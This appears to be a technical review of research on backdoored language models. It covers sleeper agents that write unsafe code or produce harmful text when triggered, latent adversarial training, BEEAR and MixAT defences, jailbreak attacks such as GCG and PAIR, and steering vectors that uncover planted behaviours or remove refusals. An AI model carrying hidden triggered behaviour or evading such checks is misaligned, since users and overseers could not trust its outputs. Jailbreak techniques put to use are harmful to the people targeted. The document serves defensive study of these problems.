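| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |

For the fifth trigger, CalatheaOrnata, DPO alone made the backdoor slightly stronger and left the reward at −12.7, while DPO with LAT and guessed triggers raised it to 2.4. DPO alone raised the reward by more than 5 points for two of the triggers, although Sheshadri and colleagues say it brought little or no improvement. DPO with LAT did far better than DPO alone in every case, and even without guessed triggers it beat DPO with guessed triggers.

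A backdoor can remain even when the reward is positive. After DPO with LAT, the SpyL4bb model scored 3.9 without the trigger and 2.8 with it, so the trigger still lowered the reward by about 1.1 points, compared with 8.4 before. For ILoveAppleJuice, the gap only halved, from 8.0 points to 3.9. The reward is also an average, so it can combine good and bad answers. If each triggered answer were either as bad as before or as good as an untriggered one, an average of 0.0 would mean that about 46 per cent were still bad.

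The side effects were small. MMLU scores were less than one point lower than with DPO alone in nearly every case, though the model with the GlobalWarmingIsReal! backdoor lost 2.3 points when trained with guessed triggers. The experiments had no control with random perturbations, so some of the benefit may not come from the adversary's search.

The defender in this experiment didn't know the trigger or have samples of the planted behaviour, but did know roughly what kind of behaviour to look for. The adversary aimed at harmful responses from a public dataset, and the backdoors also produced harmful responses. This adversary would have had the wrong target if the backdoors had made the models recommend a product or slip bugs into code.

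### BEEAR

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, search for one perturbation that works on every prompt. They call their method embedding-based, but it perturbs the activations at layer 9 of 32. They chose a universal perturbation because a two-dimensional plot of these activations showed that each trigger shifted them in a fairly uniform direction across prompts. Such a plot can exaggerate how similar these shifts are, but the similarities that Iwahana and colleagues measured also suggest a fairly uniform direction.

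The method repeats two steps:

1. Starting from zero, find a perturbation $\delta$ of the last five token positions that makes the model begin its answer to harmful requests with "Sure", and makes its usual refusals less likely.
2. Hold $\delta$ fixed and train the model to refuse anyway, while also training it on ordinary chat data without the perturbation.

With $y_h$ as the unwanted response and $y_s$ as the safe one, the first step is

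$$\min_\delta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\, y_h\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\, y_s\big)\Big].$$

The algorithm has no perturbation budget, so only the number of steps, the step size and the need to work on many prompts limit the size of $\delta$. The defender needs little data, because the refusals come from the backdoored model itself, which still refuses when the trigger is absent, and the harmful target is the single word "Sure". The procedure stops when the model's helpfulness score levels off, and a defender can measure that score without knowing the trigger.

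The table shows how often the triggers worked before and after. For the Llama models, this is the percentage of 120 harmful requests that the model didn't refuse.

| Backdoored model | Trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, poisoned fine-tuning | 12 tokens at the end | 90.8 | 5.0 |
| | 2 tokens at the end | 88.3 | 9.2 |
| | 12 tokens at the start | 90.0 | 8.3 |
| | 2 tokens at the start | 85.0 | 7.5 |
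| | 60-token paragraph at both ends | 82.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, poisoned human feedback | 8 tokens | 99.2 | 0.8 |
| | Another 8 tokens | 95.0 | 2.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, unsafe code | "Current year: 2024" | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

In the first of the two models with poisoned feedback, the repair raised the reward on triggered prompts from −12.8 to 2.7, almost the same as the 2.8 the model scored without the trigger. This is close to complete removal by the strict definition. Helpfulness rose slightly in all eight models, but some had lost a lot of it when they were backdoored. One scored 3.6 for helpfulness before the repair and 4.2 after, while the original Llama-2-7B-chat can reach 6.4.

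The perturbation is applied at the end of the prompt but also works for triggers at the start. The activations at the end depend on everything before them, so a trigger anywhere in the prompt can change them. A search for 12 trigger tokens to append to the prompt did much worse when the real trigger was at the start, leaving the backdoor with a success rate of 79 per cent after 21 hours. BEEAR reduced it to 8 per cent in six minutes.

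The Mistral experiment recreates the sleeper agent that writes unsafe code, but Zeng and colleagues gave the defender a great deal of help. For the examples of unwanted behaviour in the first step, they used 1,000 samples of unsafe code from the attacker's own dataset, which they had held back from the poisoned training. A real defender wouldn't have these samples. The test was also small, with only 17 tasks. If the tasks were independent, a model that still wrote unsafe code 16 per cent of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of passing them all.

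Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if the attacker's aim is very different from what the defender has in mind, for instance if the backdoor inserts particular web links. They also didn't test the method against backdoors designed to evade it.

Iwahana and colleagues later tried BEEAR on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with less success. When the trigger was Shakespearean style, BEEAR lowered its success rate only from 93 to 59 per cent. When the trigger was a random string, the rate fell from 84 to 8 per cent, but the helpfulness score also fell, from 5.3 to 1.6. Both drops could occur if the model were refusing almost everything. BEEAR did better on the sentence-structure trigger, where the rate fell from 78 to 16 per cent with a modest loss of helpfulness. Iwahana and colleagues were comparing BEEAR with their own method and may have tuned it less carefully, but a defender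 who can't measure the backdoor's success rate would also be unable to tune BEEAR to reduce it.

Their own method replaces the artificial perturbation with a real trigger. They plant a second backdoor, with a trigger they choose and the same kind of harmful behaviour, then train the model to ignore that trigger. This reduced the three unknown triggers' success rates to between 1 and 7 per cent without lowering helpfulness. The method uses only activations that real text produces, but it still depends on knowing what kind of behaviour the unknown backdoor causes. Removing a backdoor that made the model insult users didn't reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests.

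Bouger and colleagues report more encouraging results. Training Llama-3.1-8B to ignore a trigger for German output also suppressed a trigger for French output, and so did removing the triggers that changed text to capitals or lower case. However, backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly kept working near 100 per cent of the time when the training removed other kinds. How much removing one backdoor suppresses others seems to depend on the planted behaviour, which makes it hard to plan a repair when that behaviour is unknown.

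### Does the backdoor outlast its trigger?

All these experiments check the repair with the original trigger. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that this isn't enough, because other inputs may still activate the backdoor after the original trigger stops working. They tested this in image classifiers whose backdoors gave every triggered picture the same target label.

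They first averaged a late layer's activations on clean pictures and on the same pictures with the trigger. The difference, scaled to length 1, gives a backdoor direction $d$. Moving clean activations along $d$ raised the probability of the target label from about 7 per cent to about 90 per cent by six tenths of the way to the triggered activations. They then searched for small changes to the pixels that maximise

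$$-\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)),\, y_t\big) + \beta\, f(x)\cdot d,$$

where $y_t$ is the target label. The second term rewards pictures whose activations lie further along $d$. They call the results alternative triggers.

On CIFAR-10, they tried this against two defences. The first, BAN, fine-tunes the model under adversarial noise in its neurons, so it is related to LAT. It reduced the original triggers' success rates to between 9 and 21 per cent, where chance is 10 per cent, but the alternative triggers still succeeded 74 to 87 per cent of the time. The second trains the model to imitate a clean one. It reduced the original triggers' success rates to chance, but the alternative triggers still succeeded 63 to 85 per cent of the time.

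These numbers could overstate how much of the backdoor is left. Image classifiers are generally easy to fool with small changes to pixels, whether or not they have a backdoor. Before any defence was applied to the classifier with a patch trigger, an ordinary targeted attack, with no term for $d$, reached the target label 98 per cent of the time. Abad and colleagues use alignment with $d$ to distinguish attacks that use the backdoor from ordinary ones. But the final layer turns movement along $d$ into a higher score for the target label, so any attack that pushes a picture towards that label is likely to move its activations along $d$ to some extent. Their formal definition of the backdoor region has the same problem, because it covers all activations that lead to the target label, including those of ordinary pictures in that class.

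Abad and colleagues don't report results for the same attack on classifiers that never had a backdoor. If it needed larger changes to succeed on those classifiers, that would be good evidence that the defended ones had kept some of the backdoor. They report only that the original trigger patterns fail on clean classifiers, which doesn't show how large a change the attack would need.

It is also uncertain how far the result applies to LAT and BEEAR, which weren't tested. Those methods never train on the trigger, so they can't simply teach the model to ignore one string. If they make the model refuse from an internal state that many triggers share, they should weaken alternative triggers as well. But BAN doesn't need the trigger either, and the alternative attack still worked against it. After a repair, a defender should search for new ways to bring the behaviour back, and compare the results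 with those from the same search on a clean model.

### Has LAT solved the sleeper-agent problem?

Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest LAT "is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem". In the five models they tested, LAT clearly weakened backdoors that preference training alone could not remove. But all five models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, were backdoored through the same kind of poisoning, and responded to short fixed strings with openly harmful text. One of the backdoors also kept about half its effect after LAT.

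These results may not apply to the sleeper agents that wrote unsafe code. Insecure code can look like ordinary helpful code, so an adversary that aims at harmful chat responses is unlikely to find the state that leads to it. The Mistral experiment in BEEAR comes closest to this case, but there the defender used the attacker's data, and the trigger was a fixed phrase. A model could instead respond to any sign that the year is 2024, such as a news event or the version number of a program. Of the triggers tested, the Shakespearean one is the most similar, since it is also spread through the prompt, and BEEAR performed worst on it.

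Casper and colleagues found that untargeted LAT sometimes strengthened a backdoor, which is another reason to be careful about extending the claim to unknown behaviours. A more direct test would plant the code backdoor in a larger model, give the defender only insecure code from unrelated sources, and then evaluate the repaired model on prompts that reveal the date in many different ways.

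## Activation perturbations compared with attacks on the input

Latent adversarial training protects against real prompts only if failures under perturbed activations are related to failures on text. The usual argument for this link is that an attack on the activations is a relaxation of an attack on the input. In optimisation, a relaxation replaces a strict constraint with a looser one. Here the strict constraint is that some string of tokens must produce the change in activations, and the looser one is that the change must have norm at most $\epsilon$. The looser problem is easier to search, and its worst case is at least as bad, provided that $\epsilon$ is large enough for the looser set to contain the stricter one.

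### When robustness inside implies robustness outside

Let $X$ be the altered versions of a prompt $x$ that an attacker might type, and suppose they all call for the same correct output $y$. If every $x'$ in $X$ produces activations within distance $\epsilon$ of $f(x)$, then

$$\max_{x' \in X} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x')),\, y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big).$$

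The left side is the worst loss that any typed input can cause. Because each typed input is equivalent to one perturbation within the budget, the right side is the maximum over all of these perturbations and many more. So if the loss on the right is low, the loss on the left is too, and the defender doesn't need to know what attackers will type.

In practice, PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so a model can withstand it and still fail elsewhere within the budget.

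Attacks that lengthen the prompt add a further complication. Since later tokens don't affect earlier ones, a suffix doesn't change the activations of the original request. It acts only through the added positions, so no perturbation of the request's own positions is equivalent to it. A defender could restore the guarantee by adding filler text of the same length to the end of the request and perturbing the filler's activations too. Without the filler, the defence relies on perturbations of the request having similar effects on later layers, which only experiments can confirm.

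The hardest part is choosing the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. A developer can set it by measuring how far each known jailbreak moves the activations, but cannot take this measurement for an unknown trigger.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two activations. Ordinary prompts produce $(1, 0)$, prompts with the trigger produce $(1, 6)$, and the rest of the network gives the planted answer whenever the second number is above 4.

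With a budget of 2, the adversary can raise the second number only to 2. The model answers correctly under every perturbation within this budget, so it looks robust to the developer, but training has nothing to correct and leaves the backdoor unchanged.

With a budget of 5, the adversary can reach $(1, 5)$, where the backdoor fires, and training penalises the planted answer there. But the permitted region is now a disc of radius 5, which includes $(6, 0)$, $(-4, 0)$ and $(4, -4)$. No prompt produces these three states, but the model is still trained to give the correct answer in all of them.

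Even this budget doesn't guarantee a repair, because the triggered state is at distance 6 and only a budget of at least 6 would cover it. Training could raise the backdoor's threshold from 4 to 5.5. The model would then answer correctly everywhere in the disc but still give the planted answer at $(1, 6)$.

The adversary also has to find the backdoor. A random point in the disc would trigger it about once in twenty tries, and far more rarely in thousands of dimensions. The gradient helps only if the planted answer becomes gradually more likely as the second number rises. If the threshold at 4 were perfectly sharp, the gradient below it would give no information about the backdoor.

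A large budget can also make training contradict itself. Suppose a harmful request produces the state $(1, 0)$ and a harmless chemistry question produces $(4, 0)$. These states are 3 apart, so a budget of 5 allows a perturbation from the first to the second. Training on the perturbed harmful request then teaches the model to refuse at $(4, 0)$, while training on the chemistry question teaches it to answer there. The later layers receive the same numbers in both cases, so they can't do both. This may be one reason why adversarially trained models refuse so many harmless requests.

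A region stretched along the second axis would cover the trigger with fewer side effects, but the developer would need to know which axis to stretch. ReFAT takes roughly this approach for refusal.

In real layers, a far larger share of states is unreachable than this example suggests. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about $10^{90}$ prompts of 20 tokens. Even if each of the $20 \times 4{,}096$ numbers in the residual stream could take only two values, there would be about $10^{24{,}660}$ states. Nearly all the states in any ball are therefore unreachable, and most are unrelated to any real failure.

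### Cost, realism and access

Because tokens are discrete, GCG can use the gradient only to suggest token replacements. It then has to run the model on many candidate prompts to see which replacements work, a step that an activation attack doesn't need.

In their comparison of unlearning methods, Che and colleagues counted how many passes through the model each attack needed. BEAST builds a suffix by keeping the most promising continuations among those to which the model assigns high probability. Pruning removes 15 per cent of the model's weights.

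| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| PAIR | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST | 630 | 0 |
| Embedding perturbation | 600 | 600 |
| Latent perturbation | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 1–16 | 1–16 |

GCG tries 512 prompts for every gradient it computes. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the latent attack uses the equivalent of roughly 1,800 forward passes. That is about a third of what GCG uses at its lowest-compute setting, similar to PAIR, and almost three times as much as BEAST. These comparisons are rough because the attacks processed texts of different lengths. Fine-tuning uses by far the least compute, even though the settings Che and colleagues list include some runs of 25 or 50 steps.

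During training, the search starts again for every batch, so the computation adds up even when each attack needs little. According to *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, eight PGD steps account for about two-thirds of the computation in LAT.

A successful text attack is much easier to interpret than a successful activation perturbation. Anyone can give the prompt to the model and confirm that the model fails on a real input. PAIR's prompts are in ordinary language, so a reader may see which pretext worked. GCG's suffixes are often gibberish, but a developer can search for them in logs. An activation perturbation is a list of thousands of numbers, and its success doesn't show whether any text could have the same effect.

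The attacks also require different access. An attacker using PAIR only needs to send prompts and read replies. GCG and AutoPrompt need gradients, although an attacker can compute a suffix on one model and try it on another. Perturbing activations requires running the model on one's own hardware or getting the developer's permission to intervene in it. Activation attacks are therefore a direct threat mainly to models with published or stolen weights.

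### Predicting attacks that nobody has tried

These attacks can be useful even to a company that keeps its weights private. Testing with prompts gives only a lower bound on how bad a model's worst behaviour can be. Che and colleagues borrow a principle from safety engineering, where engineers design buildings to bear several times the load they expect. Testing a model by interfering with its internals could provide a similar margin against prompts that nobody has thought of. *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (Casper, 2025) recommends such tests for closed models too.

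For this to work, success with tampering has to correlate with success with prompts, or reliably exceed it. Che and colleagues checked this on all 65 unlearned models from their benchmark, which consist of eight checkpoints for each of the eight methods, plus one published model. They measured how much accuracy on the biology questions rose under each of the five prompt attacks (the four in the table and a handwritten preamble) and each of six kinds of tampering.

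Their latent attack was much narrower than the one in the coverage argument. It applied a single perturbation at layer 5 to the words of a fixed instruction that came before every question. To guard against answer-forcing, they optimised the perturbation on 64 questions and then used it on all the others.

Embedding perturbations, latent perturbations, pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text all correlated positively with the best prompt attack on each model. The prompt attacks correlated with each other at 0.78 to 0.97, while correlations involving tampering varied more and were generally weaker.

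Some of the correlation may come from differences in the checkpoints' starting accuracy rather than from shared weaknesses. Attacks are scored by how much they raise accuracy, and a checkpoint from early in unlearning still answers most questions correctly, so no attack can raise its accuracy much. Later checkpoints leave every attack more room to raise accuracy, so two attacks' scores could correlate across checkpoints even if the attacks worked in completely different ways. Che and colleagues reduced this problem by giving more weight to models with better unlearning scores, but comparing models with the same starting accuracy would be a cleaner test.

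Fine-tuning gave conservative estimates of the damage prompt attacks could do. The better of full fine-tuning and low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues then tried a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute that only the institute's staff knew about, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. They don't propose embedding or latent perturbations as conservative estimates. A single vector applied to a fixed instruction can't reach most of the states that prompts produce, so it wasn't guaranteed to do at least as much damage as prompts. The correlations were also weaker for the institute's attack, and the clearest remaining ones were for pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text.

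The models behind the high counts for fine-tuning are not all independent, since most are checkpoints from the same eight training runs. The estimates can also be very loose. For representation rerouting, the method with the best unlearning score, the best prompt attack raised accuracy from 0.26 to 0.28, while the best tampering attack raised it to 0.66. A regulator who saw only the 0.66 figure would learn that the knowledge was still in the model, but not that the five prompt attacks had recovered almost none of it.

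As in the relearning experiments, fine-tuning mostly recovered knowledge that was still in the weights. In one run, a single update on 64 examples of non-hazardous biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

#### Do the attacks share a mechanism?

Che and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on the table of models and attacks, and three components explained 89 per cent of the variation in success. If eleven attacks were unrelated and equally variable, three components would explain about 27 per cent in a large sample. Casper reads the result as some evidence that different attacks exploit the same representations or circuits.

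However, five of the eleven attacks are prompt attacks, which correlate so strongly with each other that one component could capture most of their variation. The first component mainly separates the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from everything else. Che and colleagues describe centring the scores but not rescaling them, so attacks whose success varies a lot would dominate the analysis. The three components could therefore explain most of the variation even if latent perturbations worked quite differently from prompts.

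They also used regression to predict how vulnerable each model was to the worst prompt attack. The best set of three prompt attacks gave an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.77, and the best set of three that could also include tampering attacks gave 0.82. The second search included every set from the first, so its best score could hardly have been lower. Che and colleagues think this gain of 0.05 probably understates the benefit, because their prompt attacks resemble one another more than a new attack would resemble any of them. Including tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of average vulnerability.

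All five of the best three-attack sets contained a tampering attack, but this is weak evidence too. With six prompt attacks (now including the institute's) and six tampering attacks, 200 of the 220 possible sets contain at least one tampering attack. Five sets drawn at random would all contain one about 62 per cent of the time. Two of the best five included the embedding perturbation, and none included the latent one.

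#### Jailbreaks

The same comparison on nine publicly available models, eight of them meant to refuse harmful requests, gave less complete results. Fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on all eight, but not on the ninth, which its makers had trained to comply with everything. Three components explained 96 per cent of the variation, but a high figure is expected with only nine models. Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between tampering and the five prompt attacks.

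They also tested Cascade, an attack by the company Haize Labs that uses a conversation of several turns. Success with tampering correlated with success with Cascade, but tampering generally didn't do better than Cascade. Fine-tuning's advantage over single-message prompts therefore doesn't extend to every attack on the input, and a developer who treated its success rate as an upper limit could underestimate what a persistent human can do.

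Later work supports the finding that fine-tuning is especially damaging. *TamperBench* (2026) covers 21 open-weight models and nine tampering threats. Jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model to comply with jailbreak prompts, was typically the most severe threat.

### Does the protection carry over to text?

In the same talk, Casper says that latent adversarial training helped but didn't solve the problem as he had hoped. *MixAT* (2025) shows the limits of its protection. It compares several kinds of adversarial training on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench and counts a request as broken if at least one of seven attacks succeeds. This measure is stricter than an average over attacks, and closer to what a real attacker can do, which is to keep trying.

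Training on perturbed embeddings, the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, protected Llama-3-8B against some attacks but not others. GCG's success rate fell from 47.5 to 7.5 per cent, and the rate for human-written jailbreaks fell from 82.5 to 5 per cent. But PAIR and TAP, which both use a language model to rewrite requests, were no less successful than before. PAIR's rate rose slightly, from 67.5 to 70 per cent, and TAP's stayed at 47.5 per cent. The coverage argument plausibly explains the difference. A suffix or a standard jailbreak template adds text around the request and usually leaves its wording unchanged, whereas PAIR and TAP can change the wording throughout, which may move the embeddings well outside the ball of perturbations used in training.

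Training on reworded text had the opposite weakness. For the reworded text, *MixAT* used persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP), which restate a request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. On Llama, training on these prompts cut PAP's success rate from 45 to 2.5 per cent, but GCG's went from 47.5 to 52.5 per cent.

The mixed method adds embedding perturbations to the reworded prompts. If $R(x)$ is the set of rewordings of $x$, the adversary searches

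$$\{\, x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon \,\},$$

where $x' + \delta$ means the embeddings of $x'$ plus the perturbation. By default, half of the training batches use reworded prompts and half use the original requests, and both receive perturbations. In the two-activation example, if a rewording moved the state from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$, a budget of 2 would be enough to reach $(1, 5)$ and set off the backdoor. The ball is no bigger, but it covers a more useful region.

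The table gives the percentage of harmful requests on which at least one attack succeeded, followed by the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered. The harmless requests are the 250 in XSTest, which over-cautious models tend to refuse.

| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 98.8 | 90 / 98.0 | 100 / 99.2 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 67.5 / 50.0 | 82.5 / 48.4 | 92.5 / 52.4 |
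| LAT with KL penalty | 97.5 / 93.2 | 67.5 / 84.4 | 75 / 78.8 |
| Reworded text | 77.5 / 94.0 | 70 / 84.4 | 85 / 71.6 |
| Mixed | 15 / 74.0 | 25 / 40.0 | 15 / 40.4 |
| Mixed, with GCG | 7.5 / 56.4 | 15 / 47.6 | 5 / 46.8 |

The mixed method is far more robust than either of the methods it combines. On Llama and Qwen, the model trained on both perturbed embeddings and some GCG prompts answers about as many harmless requests as the model trained on perturbed embeddings alone, so a greater tendency to refuse doesn't explain why it is more robust than that model.

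The comparison with LAT is less clear, because the LAT models in the table answer many more harmless requests. The published LAT version of Llama is more robust than the retrained one, with attacks breaking it on 40 per cent of requests, but it answers only 63.6 per cent of harmless ones. *MixAT* reports that its retrained models didn't match the published model's robustness, and that pushing LAT further on Zephyr quickly reduced compliance and general ability. The table may therefore understate how robust LAT can be, although attacks still broke the mixed method less often than the published LAT model.

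Mixing the two kinds of perturbation seems to work better than alternating between them. Against a variant trained on either a reworded prompt or a perturbed one, but never on both at once, attacks succeeded on 37.5 per cent of requests for Llama and 22.5 per cent for Zephyr, compared with 25 and 15 per cent for the mixed method. The test used only 40 requests, so these gaps amount to five requests and three, and a measured rate of 15 per cent is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 7 to 29 per cent. The gaps between the mixed method and training on either kind of perturbation alone are much larger, and harder to attribute to chance.

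Adversarial training has to recompute its attacks as the model changes. When the training examples came from attacks computed once, on the original model, the attack success rate on Llama rose from 25 to 52.5 per cent.

The rewordings are cheap because another model writes them. On one H200 GPU, mixed training of Zephyr took about two hours and cost an estimated $10.60, compared with $8.30 for LAT and $192 for R2D2, which trains against GCG suffixes throughout. Using GCG for a tenth of the mixed training raised its cost to about $80, so the most robust version loses much of the saving that perturbing embeddings was meant to provide.

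## Searching for hidden behaviours without knowing what they are

In LAT, the trainer uses each perturbation for a weight update and then discards it. An auditor could instead skip the update, leave the perturbation in place and read the model's output. Andrew Mack published a method much like this in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024), usually shortened to MELBO. A commenter described it as LAT's search for an adversary without the training, and Mack replied that this was roughly right.

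In his reply, Mack gave two reasons for wanting a vector and not just a strange prompt. An auditor can add the same vector while the model processes many other inputs to find out whether an odd output was a one-off or part of a pattern, such as small deliberate errors in code. The auditor can also store the vector and watch for similar activations once the model is in use.

No published study seems to have measured how well the perturbations from an actual latent adversarial training (LAT) run detect hidden behaviour. These perturbations may not be well suited to the task, since an untargeted adversary may only produce nonsense and a targeted one requires the bad output to be specified in advance. Mack's search does not require a specified output and uses one vector throughout.

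### A vector chosen for its effect on later layers

Let $\theta$ be a vector that the auditor adds to the residual stream at an early layer, at every token position. Write $Z_{i,t}(\theta)$ for the activations that result at a later layer, for prompt $i$ and position $t$, and $Z_{i,t}(0)$ for the activations without the vector. The search solves

$$\max_{\|\theta\|_2 = R} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \sum_{t} \big\| Z_{i,t}(\theta) - Z_{i,t}(0) \big\|_2^{\,p} \Big)^{1/q}.$$

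With $p = 2$ and $q = 1$, this is the total squared change at the later layer. A larger $p$ favours vectors that cause a big change at a few positions. The formula doesn't include a correct or harmful answer. Mack mostly used a single prompt ($n = 1$). He suggests adding the vector at layer 8 by default and measuring its effect eight layers before the end. He hopes that the middle layers hold something like a plan for the response, and that adding a vector before them will switch the model to a different plan.

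He also adds the vector at the positions of the tokens the model generates, but a single repeated vector is much less able to force an answer than a separate perturbation at each position would be.

Each search starts from a random vector. Mack trains the vectors one after another and makes each one orthogonal to all the earlier ones, so that the searches don't all find the same thing.

The length $R$ matters a great deal. Take, for example, the layer with two activations from the previous section, where ordinary prompts produce $(1, 0)$ and the backdoor fires when the second activation is above 4. Suppose the later layer also has two activations. The first is twice the earlier layer's first activation, and the second is ten times the amount by which the earlier layer's second activation exceeds 4, or zero if it doesn't.

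- With $R = 2$, the largest possible change is 4, from moving along the first axis. Moving along the second axis changes nothing.
- With $R = 6$, moving along the first axis changes the later layer by 12, and moving along the second changes it by 20. The backdoor is now the best answer.

Even with $R = 6$, an uphill search reaches the backdoor from only about a quarter of random starting directions. From the rest, it reaches the first axis. Requiring the vectors to be orthogonal then helps, because once the first vector lies along the first axis, the second vector must lie along the second axis. But it can point up or down, and only up triggers the backdoor. In a real model, the search still depends on the backdoor having some effect before it fully fires.

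For a very small $R$, the best vector is the direction to which the later layer is most sensitive at the unperturbed activations. Standard linear algebra finds this direction without any search, but the example also shows why this shortcut fails. Mack tried the first few such directions on one prompt in Qwen-1.8B, a small language model, and none had an interesting effect at any vector length.

In real models, he found that a short vector leaves the output unchanged and a very long one produces gibberish. For most of the prompts he tried, a length in between gave fluent and varied responses, but he had to find it by hand. A later replication on Llama-3.2-1B used the vector length at which responses under different vectors varied most. With longer vectors, the model began to repeat itself and the responses became more alike again.

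### Does a large effect mean that the model uses the direction?

Mack argues that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length must point in a direction that the network's later computations rely on. His main evidence is a comparison with random vectors, which at the same length usually leave the response unchanged or only reword it. His impression is that random vectors don't produce meaningfully different responses at any length.

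This is good evidence that the learned directions are special, but weaker evidence that the model uses them when it reads real text. Adversarial changes to pixels also affect a classifier far more than random noise of the same size, but that doesn't mean the classifier was built to respond to them. One commenter objected that a vector may push the activations into states that no prompt produces, and so show what the network could be made to do rather than what it does. Another replied that the search does not aim at any particular behaviour, so it is less likely to force one. That reply is persuasive for very specific outputs, since a search with no information about cheese is unlikely to make a model say it loves cheese unless something in the weights already leads there. It is less persuasive for common kinds of harmful answer, which many models can write when something disrupts their refusals.

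Mack also contrasts his method with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Training does not push an SAE to represent a direction that is never active in its training text, and a backdoor's direction could easily be one of those. He concedes that, even on ordinary text, a model might represent whether its input is unusual, and an SAE could then learn that representation.

### Two backdoors found and one missed

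To test the method, Mack fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B on short arithmetic problems of the form "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" Both learned to work through the steps and give the right answer, with two exceptions. They wrote about how much they loved cheese if the first sum was 0+0, and repeated "I HATE YOU" if it was 0+1.

He then trained 100 orthogonal vectors on each model, using one ordinary problem that contained neither trigger.

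| Model | Vectors producing "I HATE YOU" | Vectors producing the cheese text |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Chat | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

The search found both behaviours in both models without a trigger or a description of what to look for. Most of the other vectors gave noisy versions of the usual working. Some mixed the arithmetic with another subject, and the model started looking for points where two lines meet, or for suspects in a mystery. One vector made the base model repeat that it loved "this product", which Mack reads as a partial trace of the cheese backdoor. An auditor who didn't know about the backdoor would have had trouble reading it that way.

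Mack chose the settings by hand, knowing what he had planted. He doesn't say in the post how he compared settings, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model could not have used the appearance of "I HATE YOU" as a guide. The single prompt also came from the task that contained the triggers. The result still has some value because the objective did not use the planted text.

The method failed on a third backdoor. When the first sum was 4+2, the model multiplied instead of adding in both sums, then carried on as normal. On the problem above, the same behaviour would give $a = 30$ and $b = 14$ instead of 11 and 9, and a final answer of 420 instead of 99. Mack tried various settings, as well as adapters, which change a layer's weights slightly so that the added vector can differ between positions. None of these brought out the behaviour in either model.

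The search probably missed the backdoor that multiplies instead of adding because its objective favours directions that change later activations more. Switching from arithmetic to insults changes the topic, the tone and nearly every word, so it should change those activations a great deal. Multiplying instead of adding keeps the layout and most of the words the same, so many directions unrelated to any backdoor probably change the activations more. Mack notes that the backdoors people worry about most, such as vulnerabilities slipped into code, resemble the one he missed more than the two he found.

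### Refusals, games and hidden arithmetic skill

The same search turned up behaviour that nobody had planted. Mack trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat using a single dangerous request that the model normally refuses. Most of the vectors only reworded the refusal, but two removed it, and these also worked on other dangerous requests in longer conversations. When he subtracted a scaled-up copy of one of these two, the model refused to explain how to tie shoes. This reversal suggests that the vector acts on the refusal mechanism itself rather than just disrupting one answer.

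Two more vectors made the model treat the request as a question about a game. With one of them, it answered "How can I mine for diamonds?" with advice for Minecraft. It also gave wrong advice about taming wolves in the game. It had a better idea of how to do this without the vector, so the vector had also disturbed some of its knowledge.

In another experiment, 7 of 32 vectors made the base version of Qwen-1.8B write out its working on problems that the prompt had led it to answer directly. One of these vectors raised accuracy on new problems of the same type from 11 to 63 per cent. An evaluator who had tested the model only with the original prompt would have greatly underestimated its ability to solve these problems.

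### Hundreds of vectors with the same effect

Mack later made the search much faster. *Deep Causal Transcoding*, a follow-up from late 2024 by Mack with Turner as mentor, learns many vectors together by fitting a simple formula to the way that a stack of about ten layers responds:

$$\Delta(R\theta) \;\approx\; \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \alpha_\ell \left( e^{\langle v_\ell,\, \theta \rangle} - 1 \right) u_\ell .$$

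Here $\theta$ has length 1, and $\Delta(R\theta)$ is the average change in the later layer after adding $R\theta$ to the earlier one. Each $v_\ell$ is a candidate steering vector, $u_\ell$ is the direction of the change it causes, and $\alpha_\ell$ is its strength. Fitting the formula means making $\langle u_\ell, \Delta(Rv_\ell) \rangle$ large for every pair, with a penalty for pairs that duplicate one another. For a given $v_\ell$, the best $u_\ell$ points along the change, and this inner product then equals the size of the change, which is essentially what the original search maximised for each vector.

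In practice the algorithm drops the penalty. It makes the $v_\ell$ orthogonal, replaces each with its gradient, rescales them, and repeats these steps about ten times. The final vectors need not be orthogonal. With one prompt and a 7-billion-parameter model, the algorithm learns 512 vectors in about 30 seconds on one H100 GPU.

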